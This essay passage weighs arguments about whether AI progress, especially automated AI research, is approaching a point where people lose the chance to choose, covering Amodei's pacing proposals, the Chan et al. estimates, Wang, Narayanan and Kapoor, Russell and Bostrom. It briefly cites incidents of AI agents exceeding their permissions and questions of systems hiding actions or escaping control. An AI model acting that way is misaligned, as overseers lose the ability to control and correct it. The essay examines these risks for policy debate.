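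Such records are much less useful for judging whether people can keep control of these systems. To judge that, researchers need to know whether systems hide what they are doing, whether they could keep running on computers their developers don't manage, and whether people could cope after switching them off. The most informative test would be to let a very capable system try to escape for good, but nobody can run that test safely. People might also fail to notice when it became too late to regain control.

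Whether governments and companies still have a choice depends mostly on politics and money. The relevant evidence is how long laws take to pass, whether rivals would keep an agreement to slow down, and whether investors would let a company stop. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in The Lord of the Rings who needs a whole day to say hello.

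AI could take over AI research, become smarter than its makers, or leave people without the freedom to choose, and any one of these could happen without the others. A company could hand nearly all its research to machines that its staff could still shut down. A government whose army and banks came to depend on software could lose its freedom to choose, even if that software were no smarter than its makers. So evidence that AI is taking over AI research does not by itself show that time for a decision is running out.

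### The warnings of 2026

In January 2026, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay about the danger of "powerful AI". He describes this as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields that can work alone for weeks and run as millions of copies. He asks what a national security adviser would think if a country of 50 million such geniuses suddenly appeared. He writes that powerful AI might be only one or two years away, though it could also take much longer. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

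Amodei had earlier asked only for limited rules and said that stronger action would need better evidence of imminent danger. By September he wanted companies to slow down. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation. He and others also cite incidents in which AI agents exceeded their permissions.

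Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling powerful systems from that year's weak models. Current models are capable enough to study, so he thinks an extra year or two would now greatly reduce the risk. This argument holds only if researchers have a good use for the extra time.

Employees of AI companies had already published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal means of slowing automated AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories at its launch, all from companies building frontier models, and Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind,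 OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) explains that these tools are for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary, so someone could sign the letter without thinking that it was necessary yet.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names the reason companies might want the government's help. Suppose two companies would each score the outcomes like this:

| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
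|---|---|---|
| We slow down | 3 | 1 |
| We race | 4 | 2 |

Each company gets one more point by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2. They would each get 3 if both slowed down, and an enforceable rule could make that happen. But if a company doubts that its rivals in other countries will obey the rule, it faces the same problem again.

The most detailed case for urgency comes from Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. The group of 22 includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and that a model uses about 5 × 10⁵ tokens on a researcher's working day of tasks. The company could therefore run the equivalent of

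10¹³ / (5 × 10⁵) = 20 million researchers

They allow for a tenfold error in either direction and assume that AI as good as expert researchers would cost about as much to run as today's systems.

They then estimate how fast software would improve if AI did all the research. Averaging estimates from three areas of AI research, they find that each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take

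4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start. The calculation leaves out shortages of data and computing power. It also requires r, the return on research effort, to be above 1, but in two of the three areas the plausible range extends below 1.

Chan and colleagues argue that this could create a crossroads because institutions move more slowly than AI. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one patient at a time. Laws and treaties are also slow, so governments would have to prepare them before an intelligence explosion began. After that, they say, the chance to act may close. They acknowledge that experiments and supply chains could hold back even superhuman systems, and that AI could also speed up safety research.

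On 30 November Amodei proposed a way to limit the speed of the loop. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for a law, and *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) gives the details. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. The loop could then run at most six times a year with a 60-day wait, or four times with a 90-day wait. The rule would not limit the size of each improvement, and companies could keep using older models during the wait.

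### From one proof to every field

Alexandr Wang expects the crossroads sooner than most. On 22 November, two days after Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Wang wrote that humanity's actions over the next year would have great consequences for its future. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj 2026) quotes his reasoning. In December 2024, models began to solve the hardest problems in an American school mathematics competition. Wang says those problems demand far more intelligence than most people's daily work, and that models became good at coding and cybersecurity over the next two years.

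He applies the same reasoning to the Riemann hypothesis, which he thinks may be the most demanding problem humanity has devised. He argues that AI research is easier, so models will be intelligent enough to automate it. He says that all they now lack to surpass people in every other field is "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation".

The argument assumes that all intellectual work lies on one scale of difficulty, so that a system able to do the hardest task can do all the easier ones. This is a fair rule of thumb for people, since those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, but it fails badly for machines. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, years before computers could reliably tell a cat from a dog in a photograph.

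We can test this reasoning on Wang's earlier milestone. If school competition problems already demanded more intelligence than ordinary work, models should soon have been able to do much of that work. But ten months after that milestone, the best AI agent still failed nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Either those projects required kinds of intelligence that the competition didn't test, or the gaps that Wang considers secondary caused nearly all the failures.

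Those gaps can also take a long time to close. An experienced nurse's skill is mostly know-how that nobody has written down. Experiments are slow too, and even a very clever designer can't speed up a drug trial that follows patients for five years.

Wang could reply that coding did improve enormously within two years of the competition results. But computers can check answers in coding, as in mathematics, so this progress is weak evidence about fields where they can't.

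Even if Wang is right about superiority, he would still have to justify his deadline by showing which choices will be open in November 2026 but not a year later. CzechCrunch's *Atomová bomba je proti tomu domácí úkol* notes that his post did not say what AI companies should change. The next day, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he wrote that the current path was not inevitable and pointed to Mark Zuckerberg's call for companies to use most of their computing power for serving customers instead of for self-improvement.

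### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case against the claim that a crossroads is near in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades and left people in charge. They distinguish three stages: inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and adopting those products. They argue that each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move, so a sudden improvement in models does not cause an equally sudden change in society.

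Electric motors took decades to make factories much more productive, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can kill. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It had performed well in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Experiences like this make hospitals cautious, which gives regulators time to respond.

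They also distinguish a system's intelligence from its power. A very capable model can do little without access to money, machines or computer networks, and people decide how much access to give it. They expect supervising AI to become a growing share of human work. If they are right, governments will get many chances to correct mistakes, and no single year will be decisive. The modest gains that researchers have measured in ordinary workplaces fit this view well.

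But slow adoption elsewhere does not prevent AI companies from automating their own research. They can use a new model on the day they finish training it, without persuading any hospital or bank to buy it. Chan and colleagues think AI research may be automated before most other work, partly because nearly all of it takes place on computers and much of it has clear measures of success. So Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the economy even if machines take over most AI research within a few years.

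Whether that would matter depends on what the resulting systems could do without anyone adopting them. Someone can use AI to attack a hospital's network even if the hospital has never bought any AI, whereas a new drug designed by AI still has to go through trials. The case for slow change is therefore much stronger for AI's benefits, which usually require people's cooperation, than for harms that don't require the victim's consent.

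Narayanan and Kapoor favour government measures that would help society withstand many kinds of failure, such as better defences against cyberattacks. They are wary of rules that restrict advanced AI to a few companies, because a mistake by one of those companies could then affect everybody.

### Other times that seemed decisive

People have often believed they were living at a turning point. Thousands of Americans expected the return of Christ in October 1844. In 1960 the British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said some nuclear bombs were certain to go off within ten years unless countries limited their weapons. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s.

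The philosopher William MacAskill puts this doubt in terms of probability. If humanity survives for a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species, it will last 10,000 centuries. Without further information, the chance that ours is the most influential is 1 in 10,000. Raising that to even odds would take evidence about 10,000 times more likely to appear if ours is the most influential century than if it isn't. Tests and forecasts of AI could not provide evidence nearly that strong.

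History can contain many crossroads, so the claim that AI is bringing one near doesn't require it to be the most important. We also know that only a few generations have had the technology to destroy civilisation, and that no earlier generation could build machines that do research. Treating the present as a date picked at random from a million years is therefore a poor starting point for judging it.

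The nuclear example also partly supports those who warn. Snow's deadline passed without a nuclear attack, but the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war. Afterwards, they set up a direct line between their leaders and agreed to limit nuclear tests. Snow was wrong about the outcome, but the danger was real and governments faced important choices. The long record of false alarms is a good reason to distrust a feeling that everything depends on the next year, but a much weaker reason to reject a specific argument about what AI systems can do.

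### What the people who warn stand to gain

Many of the people who warn about AI also sell it, and a warning that a product may soon be too powerful to control also advertises its power. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, as saying that the big companies were jumping on a "hype train". Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, less than two weeks before Amodei proposed his legislation. According to *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), the company's shares rose by 5% on the day he proposed it, which at least suggests that investors were not alarmed.

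Regulation could also protect the companies that ask for it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, objects in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that large companies would help write complex rules and can afford the lawyers needed to comply with them. He adds that Amodei says much about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down.

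A company that is behind would benefit from a slowdown in a different way. If every company moved computing power from self-improvement to serving customers, the companies with the best self-improving systems would give up the most. Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* covers both Wang's warning and the performance of Meta's own models.

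The usual reply is that some of the people giving these warnings are asking for limits on their own work. Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. The company is also testing a 14-day wait before its most advanced new models can help improve their successors.

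These steps are a real sacrifice, but a small one compared with what the warnings describe. A 14-day wait would allow up to 26 rounds of improvement a year, far more than any company now completes. Anthropic also released new frontier models in November, although it has since put further general releases on hold until it can better detect misuse. Signing the employees' letter was a smaller sacrifice, since the letter limits nobody's work until governments act. But many signatories probably own shares whose value depends on rapid progress, so self-interest isn't an obvious reason for them to sign.

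Commercial interest also can't explain why people outside the companies give similar warnings. Bengio runs a nonprofit, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Some critics think Amodei's proposals are too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei gives no reason to believe that AI can be built safely, or that Anthropic would notice in time if it couldn't. An AI company has an obvious interest in saying both that AI is dangerous and that the company can be trusted to build it.

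Readers should give little weight to a chief executive's opinion without supporting data, but they shouldn't discount a good argument because a chief executive makes it. Independent evaluators could make company warnings more credible by checking the evidence behind them, if the companies let them see and publish enough of it.

### Preparing without a date

Stuart Russell argues in *Human Compatible* that we can begin preparing for superhuman AI without knowing when it will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to start work on a solution. When to start depends on how long the preparation takes compared with the time available.

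Suppose it takes ten years to learn how to control superhuman systems, and someone thinks there is a 10% chance that such systems will arrive within ten years and a 30% chance that they will arrive within 20. Starting the work now leaves a 10% chance of finishing too late, and waiting ten years to start raises that to 30%. This person therefore has a strong reason to start now, even though they think superhuman AI probably won't arrive within 20 years.

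Russell also warns against relying on experts who say a breakthrough is far away. In a speech in September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and, by the next day, had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Such quick reversals are rare, so the example shows only that a confident expert can be wrong about timing.

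One weakness of the asteroid comparison is that astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and work out how to deflect it, but nobody knows what a superhuman AI system will look like. The AI researcher Andrew Ng once compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that we are already working to get there, and that it would be foolish to send people to Mars without asking what they will breathe. But preparation can still start too early to be useful, and Amodei says a pause in 2023 would have been too early.

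Russell's argument therefore best supports preparations that are cheap and useful under many forecasts, such as research on control, reports from companies about how much of their research AI does, and ways to verify an agreement. It does not by itself justify precautions such as stopping all AI development, which would delay benefits for billions of people. To justify that, we would also need to know roughly how large the danger is and how much a delay would reduce it.

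### What waiting would cost

Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book made many people worry about superintelligence, argued in 2026 that delaying it is dangerous too. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarises in *Import AI 445*, Bostrom reasons that everyone alive today will eventually die without much better medicine, which a superintelligence might provide. He concludes that people's life expectancy would be higher if somebody developed superintelligence reasonably soon, even at some risk of killing everyone.

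A simplified calculation shows how the risks compare. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. Suppose that launching a superintelligence now has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that each year of safety research reduces the remaining risk by a fifth. The chance that a typical person lives to see a successful launch is:

- launching now: 1 − 0.20 = 80%
- launching after one year: 0.9925 × (1 − 0.16) ≈ 83.4%

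Waiting is better here for about eight years, after which another year of delay would lose more lives than the research would save. If the risk starts at 3%, waiting a year lowers the chance from 97% to 96.9%, so launching immediately is better. Bostrom similarly finds that the best delay is usually no more than a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow.

This calculation includes only people who are alive now, and the answer depends heavily on that choice. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom argued that for a utilitarian who also counts people who could live in the future, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Someone who accepts that reasoning should be willing to wait much longer, as long as waiting makes the launch safer.

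Bostrom doubts that an early pause would help. It might lead to bad permanent regulation, or exempt the military and leave it with the most powerful systems. He recommends moving quickly towards AGI but being ready to slow down near the end, when researchers have the most capable systems to study and a short pause would help most. Clark says critics might compare this to catching a falling knife, since stopping too early or too late could do great harm.

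The plan also requires people to recognise the final stage when they reach it and to be able to stop then. If AI research speeds up as much as Chan and colleagues think it might, the stage when a pause is most useful could last only a few months. Governments could not negotiate an agreement and build the means to verify compliance in that time. Someone who accepts Bostrom's case against slowing down now therefore still has a good reason to support developing the tools for a slowdown in advance, as the employees' letter asks.
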